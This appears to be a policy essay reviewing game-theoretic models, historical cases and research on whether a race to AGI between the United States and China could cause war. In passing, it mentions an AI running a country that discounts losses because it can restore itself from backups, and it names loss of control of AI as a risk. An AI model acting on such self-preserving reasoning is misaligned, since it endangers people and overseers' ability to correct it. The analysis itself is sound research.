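Much of this disagreement is about time. A disarming strike would become possible only if one state gained a large lead in AI, used it to build satellites, drones and interceptors, and had them all working before its rival responded. The American lead is a matter of months, while the Trump administration itself estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build. Unless AI greatly speeds up construction as well as design, or the lead grows much longer, China would have similar AI long before the shield was ready and could use it to hide and protect its forces.

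*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches different conclusions for different countries, because the time that nuclear weapons provide helps only a state that can use it to improve its own AI and weapons. China probably can. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent might hold for a while and then become obsolete. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. China's deterrent therefore looks safest, and the United States and China are the pair most often expected to fight over AI. Russia may be the harder case, since it has one of the two largest arsenals and good reason to fear that its arsenal will stop deterring attacks.

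Fearon's side has to assume that the defender notices the threat in time and spends money on countermeasures, and that no leader would attack without near-certainty of success. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives some support for the second assumption, noting that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. But a very fast takeoff could leave a rival vulnerable for a time, and some leaders care less than others about losing a city. One reader of the forum essay pointed out that an AI in charge of a country might care even less, because it could restore itself from backup copies.

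The sceptics have the stronger case as long as the United States and China are only months apart in AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that even superintelligence would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch in retaliation. If one country had a lead of several years and factories that could build weapons very quickly, nobody can predict the outcome with much confidence.

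### Fear of losing the deterrent

Even if AGI never makes a disarming strike possible, a leader who wrongly expects one may attack first or put nuclear forces on alert. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis. Such fear can make deterrence more fragile long before a disarming strike is possible. Suppose better sensors let a first strike destroy 80% of a 600-warhead arsenal instead of 30%. The 120 surviving warheads would still deter any calm attacker. But in a crisis, a leader who could lose 480 warheads has a new reason to launch them early, and the other side, knowing this, has a new reason to strike sooner.

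A rival's AI is hard to measure, which Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* counts among the main differences from the nuclear age. This difficulty also makes slower false alarms more likely, such as a mistaken belief that a rival has pulled ahead. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in bombers and then in missiles, even though analysts could at least try to count both.

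Governments would probably respond before anyone had built the weapons they feared. Pimpale expects larger arsenals, shorter decision times, and more reliance on launching as soon as sensors indicate an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that AGI could easily disarm a nuclear power, partly because nuclear weapons are simple, scattered and not connected to any network. They worry more about the precautions governments might take. A country worried about drones killing its president might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically, and either would raise the risk of accidental war.

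*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an early paper on the danger of better sensors, offered three broad ways to manage it: strengthen deterrence, rely more on defences, or negotiate to keep second strikes viable. Pimpale is pessimistic about negotiation because the leading state would give up an advantage and get little back. That view of the leader's interests seems too narrow, because the leader would also gain if a frightened rival took its missiles off high alert.

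### Quick victories without nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons protect a country's own territory much better than its interests elsewhere. As Goldstein and Salib note, the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Washington could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. They think a state with AGI could win proxy wars fairly freely, and that the United States probably could not deter Chinese expansion in the South China Sea if it lacked AGI. So AI could still lead to great-power war by making a quick conventional victory look possible.

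Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to defeat another advanced military. A competent enemy makes itself unpredictable. If it tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to defend, even the most brilliant general will choose the open road only half the time. Germany's successful invasion of France in 1940 was a gamble, because the French and British could have cut the German army off if they had seen sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

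There are also limits to what speed can achieve. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and a weapon that gives one side a big advantage becomes a priority target for the enemy. An army run by AGI would need a constant supply of new machines, so its factories would limit how fast it could fight. After a victory it would still have to govern. The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength.

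These arguments work best when the opponents are fairly close in capability. Randomisation hides a plan only until the troops move, so an attacker with complete surveillance and very fast weapons might not need to predict the plan. Ukraine and Russia can also copy each other within months, but a country several years behind could not catch up that quickly. Weisiger accepts that an unprepared army would do badly, and the Gulf War is evidence for this.

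Fearon agrees with much of this and expects AGI to favour the defence, because attackers would have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. If both sides could launch cyberattacks, this could even make war slightly less likely, since no commander could be sure that a complicated operation would work. But he allows for two important exceptions. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and a state that could shut down its enemy's communications while protecting its own might gain a large short-term advantage.

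### How AGI might turn into power

Military force is only one of the ways in which AGI could change the balance. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, lists five. It places one general limit on all of them: a state has to get AGI to do specific, valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that will prove unworkable. The limit would apply differently to each:

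- Economic growth and productive capacity. By Fearon's reasoning, a vastly richer state still could not invade a nuclear power. It might outlast one, however, as the United States outlasted a Soviet Union that was struggling to afford the arms race.
- Influence over the world's information. Weisiger doubts that any message is perfect enough to turn people against their own core interests. People who suspect that they are hearing AGI propaganda may resist more stubbornly.
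- New military capabilities. A brilliant design for a drone swarm has to pass through engineering, factories and training, and Fearon thinks the biggest advantage may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best.
- Misalignment or loss of control on a large scale. Here a state could lose power by succeeding, since an AI able to defeat a rival's armed forces would also be a threat to the country that built it.
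- Downstream political effects. CNAS wants programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society, for fear that cohesion will break down. A government facing unrest over lost jobs would find it hard to make full use of a lead abroad.

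## Game models of the AI race

Fearon's bargaining model explains why states might fight over a shift in power. Game models of the AI race cover an earlier step, in which two states decide to hurry towards AGI even though both know that hurrying is dangerous. Few of these models include a war, but they are relevant to the risk of war because a race makes power shift faster and gives governments less time to reach agreements.

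Suppose each of two states can race or hold back. A state that races is more likely to get AGI first, but it takes less care, which endangers both states. In each cell below, the first number is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's. Higher payoffs are better.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| State 1 races | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

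This game is a prisoner's dilemma. If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. State 1 therefore races whatever it expects State 2 to do, and so does State 2 by the same reasoning. They end up with 50 each when they could have had 60. Promising to hold back would not help, because each state would do better by breaking the promise.

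Now suppose that racing is more dangerous:

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| State 1 races | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

This is a coordination game, in which each state does best by matching the choice it expects from its rival. If it expects restraint, holding back gives it a payoff of 60 instead of 46. If it expects racing, racing gives it 30 instead of 14. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but it lasts only while each trusts the other to keep to it.

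### The RAND model

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply it to countries such as the United States and China. In their model two identical countries choose, once and at the same moment, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI. They agree on what it would be worth and how dangerous it would be. Four quantities settle the outcome:

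- A, the payoff to the country that gets AGI first (not the state called A in the earlier example)
- B, the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology
- x, the chance that a country holding back gets AGI first when its rival races, which is below 0.5
- c, the cost that each country bears if either of them races

The cost c covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers, so the danger of war is part of it.

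If both countries make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. A country that races alone raises its chance to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it. The kind of game depends on how this gain compares with the cost:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c, they are in a coordination game.

Both tables above use A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so racing alone is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The value of c is 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and 30 in the coordination game.

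Crossing the threshold makes restraint possible but not guaranteed, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, however large c is. Two countries that agreed AGI could ruin them both might therefore still race. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues think shared alarm must be combined with ways to check what the rival is doing.

They also let the countries earn something from AI in each round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country picks a policy and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

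((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < return per round from holding back together − return per round from racing alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the square bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, holding back must earn at least 0.7 a year more than racing alone for restraint to last. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 6 more, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. Restraint may be hard even when AGI is far off, because better models bring in customers, so racing probably earns more in the meantime. In the coordination game, with a 10% chance of AGI each year, a country would abandon restraint if racing alone earned it about 1.6 a year more than holding back.

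Repetition helps more if the countries can punish each other. Suppose both hold back until one cheats, and then both race in every round after that. When AGI is probably many rounds away, restraint can last, provided each country does better per round when both hold back than when both race. But the other country has to notice the cheating and retaliate before AGI arrives.

### Does holding back make anyone safer?

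In RAND's model, both countries suffer the full harm c as soon as either races, even if the careful one gets AGI first. A country whose rival is racing suffers c whatever it does, so fear of c gives it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes this reasoning central to its model of the end of a race, when one side or the other is about to deploy AGI.

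In an example using Tan's formulas, AGI is worth 40 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20% chance that it causes a disaster in which each side loses 200. Going first is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.2 × 200 = −40. Both are large losses, but going first is better by 22. If each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the figures become −178 and −200, and going first is still better by 22, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whoever deploys first.

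The harm from an AI disaster no longer cancels out if leaders think they are more careful than their rivals, and it then increases the incentive to race. Suppose a government puts the chance of disaster at 20% if it deploys AGI itself and 40% if its rival does. If a disaster means a loss of 200, this difference adds 40 to the advantage of going first. If the loss is 1,000, it adds 200. The leaders most afraid of AI would have the strongest reason to rush, provided they trusted themselves more than the other side.

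Tan's result depends on the assumptions that the rival will go ahead regardless and that a state gains no safety by waiting. A small change to RAND's model shows how much the second assumption matters. If c falls on the two countries only when a country that raced gets AGI first, holding back against a racing rival leaves a 30% chance of a safe outcome. With the other numbers unchanged, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is below about 23 and a coordination game if c is between about 23 and about 53. Above that, each country does better by holding back even if the other races.

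Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume something similar in their case for a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe if it wins, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

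C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1.

C is the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and q is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it measures how far luck decides who wins. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these values of C:

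| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level states, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: depends on trust | above 8.9 |
| The same, but luck matters more (σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: depends on trust | above 2.2 |
| The same as the top row, but a smaller prize (W = 0.7) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: depends on trust | above 5.9 |
| One state ahead, with an 88% chance of winning (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, laggard races | above 3.6 |

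In the bottom row, the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, and the laggard treats this as its chance to catch up. This outcome can't occur in RAND's model because its countries are identical. There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while those who fell behind remained tempted to make them.

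Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that enough danger can stop a race. In their model, two companies can each change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, so a leader can reduce it by pausing. Of the two basic strategies, racing and pacing, only racing forms an equilibrium when the danger is low. Both do in a middle range, and only pacing does when the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

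Tan is probably right about a state whose rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system next week. For most of a race, the leader has more influence than such a state does. But if the leader is only months ahead, pausing lowers the danger for only those months unless the laggard stops too.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They then work out what would follow:

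- War. A rival would have a strong motive for preventive attack. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could still win. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no need to race. The project's data centres would be hard to hide. And if China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
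- Loss of control. A decisive advantage over every other state requires a very sudden jump in capability, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail.
- Tyranny at home. The few people who controlled a system able to defeat any foreign army could also use it against their own country's institutions.

If all this is true, winning the race is worth little more than losing it. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. This is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine (about 11%). In RAND's coordination game with c = 30, the chance would have to be above 53%. The greater the shared danger, the less a state needs to trust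 its rival in order to hold back, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

Another of their examples shows what inspections have to achieve. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, it would do better to stop.

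This is a good argument against racing for anyone who holds both assumptions. It does not apply to a leader who expects AGI to bring a large but not decisive advantage and to be easy to control, because that leader is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The durability of nuclear deterrence also weakens the assumption of decisive advantage, which weakens both the argument for racing and this one against it.

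Katzke and Futerman are also too hopeful about inspection. They accept that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to control because it would look different from civilian AI. But frontier companies build their strongest models partly to sell them, so a government could describe almost any large training run as commercial.

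### Sabotage and first strikes

States in an AI race can attack each other's programmes as well as choose how fast to develop their own. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. The two states therefore carry out sabotage in Root's game, whereas MAIM, a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance with threats of sabotage, relies on states not having to carry out the threats.

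Root then extends the model in four ways. The first three make competition fiercer and the situation less stable:

- "Wonder weapons". A breakthrough in AGI may bring destabilising new weapons. Losing the race would then endanger a state's security as well as its growth.
- Repetition. The two states face the choice again and again. This often helps cooperation, as it can in Abraham and colleagues' model, but here it makes matters worse, probably because a breakthrough could put the winner beyond punishment.
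- Pre-emptive strikes. The option to attack adds the fear of being hit first.
- Shared catastrophic risk. The dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up over time. They could create the conditions for cooperation to stop the technology spreading.

This model is the closest of these to the question of war, and it is gloomy because the two states harm each other even in a game without weapons. Cooperation against proliferation is also only a limited kind of peace, since two governments can agree to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else while still racing and sabotaging each other.

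### What rivals know about each other

Openness, a seemingly obvious remedy for mistrust, can make a race either safer or more dangerous, according to the main earlier work on it, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Each state in the model starts with a fixed level of capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the winner's safety level is the chance that everyone avoids disaster. In one version neither state knows either state's capability, in another each knows only its own, and in the third both know both.

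When states can see each other's capabilities, a wide gap leaves the laggard little hope of winning and lets the leader be careful, while a narrow gap leads both to cut corners on safety. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance determines who wins. Where luck plays a large part, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In a very decisive race between bitter rivals, public knowledge can be more dangerous.

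In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety. A lead of 0.45 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 a 90% chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with examples from the Cold War. Soviet boasting fed the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40, and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented this rush. In the case of satellites, information caused a rush when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public. The United States had been in no hurry, but it launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases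 fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and do not test it.

China and the United States are close in AI, and publishing exactly how close could do harm if small leads turn out to be decisive. Evidence that a rival is keeping an agreement is more useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a company's progress stays hidden, the harder restraint is to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Inspectors would ideally report whether a state was racing without revealing how capable its AI was, but a single look inside a data centre might reveal both.

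Restraint also depends on whether each side thinks the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) allows for companies that suspect their rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever when each is confident that the other is rational.

### Relaxing the assumptions

These models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but in the United States private companies build the leading AI. Roussel and colleagues also point out that a party facing a presidential election every four years may neglect the country's long-term interest. The companies do not always want to go faster. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rival companies soon supported the idea. A government can bind all its companies at once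 by law, while no one can bind the United States and China that way. But a government that has promised other countries restraint must also be able to make its own companies comply.

More projects also mean more possible sources of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states put less into safety if the project that loses the race can cause a disaster too, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

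The states may also disagree about the danger. Suppose State 1 thinks c is 30 and State 2 thinks it is 10, with everything else as in the tables. State 2 races whatever State 1 does. State 1 can foresee this, so it races too. One confident government is enough to start a race that a worried one would have avoided. This is a problem for the claim by Roussel and colleagues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence is American or British, including opinion polls and an executive order by President Biden, and it is weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe.

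Nobody knows the true values of A, B and c, so the exact thresholds mean little. The winner's advantage is especially uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would give a state a decisive advantage over the losers. If leaders came to share that doubt, it would have the same effect as greater fear. If B rises from 20 to 60 in RAND's model, racing alone is worth only 8, and even a cost of 10 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

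In the models by RAND, Tan, Roussel and Emery-Xu, restraint is easier when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. The models differ on whether fear of disaster also makes restraint easier. In Tan's model, splitting the prize equally removes any reason to go first. But the commitment problem arises again, because the winner could refuse to share.

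## The historical record and estimates of likelihood

The historical record offers real frequencies in place of assumed payoffs, though researchers disagree about which cases to count.

### Power shifts and major war

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues from detailed historical evidence that fear of decline causes major wars, and that the states most likely to start one are strong states that expect to decline steeply. Germany in 1914 had perhaps the best army in Europe, but Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, and German generals expected to lose their advantage by about 1917. On this reading, they used the crisis over the assassination in Sarajevo to fight while they could still win. Other historians put more weight on alliances, rigid mobilisation plans or German ambition. German leaders left plenty of evidence that they feared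 Russia, but it is hard to tell whether they would have gone to war for that reason alone.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Copeland but doubts that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over something as apparently harmless as AI research. It also gives a counterexample, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than let its rival gain an advantage. The crisis ended in a bargain, in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

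The best-known count of power shifts comes from Graham Allison of Harvard. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarises his 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The title refers to the ancient historian Thucydides, who thought Sparta's fear of a rising Athens had made war between them inevitable.

Twelve wars in 16 cases is a rate of 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93%, and even that assumes Allison's list is a fair sample. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, objects that the definitions are unclear, the selection is biased and the count leaves out other causes of war. The definitions leave a lot of room for judgement. Allison counted 11 wars in 15 cases in 2013 and 12 in 16 two years later, then swapped one peaceful case for another.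 Selection is a problem because a rivalry that ended in a famous war is easier to notice than a power shift that passed quietly. As for other causes, all twelve wars began before 1945 and the two cases since then ended peacefully, for which nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason. The 75% figure is not a usable forecast for the United States and China, and Allison acknowledges that the set is small.

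### How technology becomes national power

New technologies have usually taken decades to make one state much stronger than another. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that this shift depends more on how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the rest of its economy. The more familiar explanation is that a country rises by inventing and dominating an important new industry.

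In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries, helped by the training of large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and American firms used computers more widely.

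If AI follows this pattern, a lead of several months in the best models is a poor reason for war, because the outcome will depend on years of training people to use AI and adopting it widely. But Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and AI could spread faster than the technologies in them. A factory that bought machine tools had to find people who could use them, whereas an AI system able to do a whole job would already have much of the skill needed. The pattern also concerns economic strength, and one new weapon can change the military balance long before the economy changes, as the atomic bomb did.

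### Why the United States did not attack in 1945–49

In 1945 the United States was in a position that bargaining theory treats as especially dangerous. It alone had atomic weapons, its relations with the Soviet Union were worsening, and its leaders knew that the monopoly would end. Yet it did not attack, either before the first Soviet test in August 1949 or in the years afterwards, when it still had far more bombs.

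One reason is that the United States had little to attack with. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) puts the American stockpile at 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In 1949 a military committee estimated that a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so it could not have stopped that advance, let alone occupied the Soviet Union.

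American officials also thought they had more time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. American leaders therefore believed they could safely wait while their own arsenal grew.

Some prominent people did favour force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In a public speech in 1950, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, proposed starting a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and the air force suspended a general who had said he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. NSC-68, a secret policy review from the same year, rejected preventive war on moral grounds and because an atomic attack probably would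 not make Moscow give in.

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) describes how American officials kept returning to the idea of preventive war after the US nuclear monopoly ended and the Soviet arsenal grew. In September 1953, when the United States had more than a thousand bombs, President Eisenhower privately asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment, but he decided against it.

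The American nuclear monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey examines this confrontation alongside Chinese, Egyptian and Iraqi challenges to nuclear-armed opponents. Avey argues that a weaker state can challenge a nuclear power by keeping the threat limited, so that its opponent would lose more than it gained by using the bomb.

This is good evidence that a monopoly on a powerful weapon does not lead automatically to attack. How reassuring it is for AI depends on which restraint mattered most. China and Russia could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which is a stronger deterrent than the threat to Western Europe was. Slow production may offer less protection, because a company can copy a trained model in hours, although it still needs chips to run the copies and factories to build weapons. Moral revulsion at killing millions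 of people would do little to stop a leader from secretly disabling a data centre. Truman would also have faced a harder choice if he had known in 1948 that the monopoly had one year left.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have been more willing to attack a rival's weapons programme than to start an all-out war. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons, and tests statistically what distinguished those cases from others. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use the bomb or behave aggressively once it had one. Attacks were also more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict or the target had an authoritarian government. The prospect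 of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to deter attackers less than earlier writers had supposed.

China and the United States fought each other in Korea, and Washington regards China's government as authoritarian, so an American attack on a Chinese AI programme would fit the profile. But the retaliation in the dataset came from countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes individual cases in which the expected consequences of attacking clearly did matter. President Kennedy considered several ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, but the United States held back, partly because of the military consequences. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but also held back. India's prime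 minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, then cancelled it at the last minute.

Most of the attacks came during wars that were already under way. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it and its sites were scattered. Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025, after Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. The bombing fits the general finding that such attacks are more likely between countries with a history of violence better than it fits the forecast about Iran.

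A strike that destroys its target can still increase the danger. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower and harder technical route. According to the Modern War Institute, Saddam Hussein committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money. When the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

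The effect of an attack probably depends on how advanced the target is. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests that a country at an early stage may give up, since it would have to start again with few suppliers, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild and has a new reason to hurry. China and the United States are both advanced in AI, so a raid on either's data centres would be more likely to lead to a determined secret programme than to make the country give up.

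Attackers may also end up knowing less about the program they were trying to stop. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, last estimated the stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the bombing began. The agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit another enrichment plant on the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly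 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By then Iranian nuclear sites had been attacked again, in the war that began in February 2026, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes. Trained AI models fit on a few storage drives, so they would be much easier to hide than uranium, but the chips needed to run them at scale would not be.

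### Arms races

Political scientists have long disputed whether arms races lead to war, and Miller (2025) summarizes the main results in a teaching post. Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that disputes between major powers almost always became wars if an arms race had come first, and almost never otherwise. Paul Diehl could not reproduce this result in 1983. Wallace had not published his measure of arms races, and much of his evidence came from counting each pair of enemies in the world wars as a separate case. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested different combinations of measures and datasets and found a positive link in all of them, even without the disputed pairs from the world wars. Miller added a new test using confrontations between states that were already strategic rivals.

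| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The difference in Diehl's figures is small enough to be chance. In the two later sets, a dispute was roughly three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came first. Even so, about four in five disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and 180 of the 200 wars in Miller's data started without an arms race. Miller warns that the measure of military build-ups is still provisional.

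These tables cannot show that arms races cause wars. Two states that expect to fight over a border will both buy weapons, and may then fight for the reasons they already had. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl called for research into whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races were associated with war mainly within long-running rivalries between states.

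China and the United States have such a rivalry, with Taiwan at its centre, so a race in military AI between them belongs in the more dangerous group. A similar race between Britain and France probably would not. But these studies measured arms races by military spending and similar figures, while much of the AI race consists of private companies building products for sale. Nobody has tested whether that kind of competition has the same effect.

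### Upheaval at home

A government that lost support because AI was destroying jobs might have two reasons to risk a conflict abroad. Citizens often rally behind their leaders in a crisis, and a leader who expects to lose office anyway has less to lose from a gamble. AI would also make it easy to blame a rival country. An American president could accuse Chinese AI firms of taking American jobs, and Chinese leaders could blame American chip controls for slow growth.

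Political scientists call a war started for such reasons diversionary. The standard example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, when the ruling junta faced protests and an economic crisis. The junta fell from power after losing the war.

The statistical evidence is mixed on whether leaders at risk of losing office are more likely to start conflicts. Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides found in *War Politics* (1995) that, between 1953 and 1988, the chance that the United States would start or escalate a conflict was over 60% in years when the president could seek re-election and the economy was weak, and about 30% in other years. But *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, covered leaders of many countries and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis.

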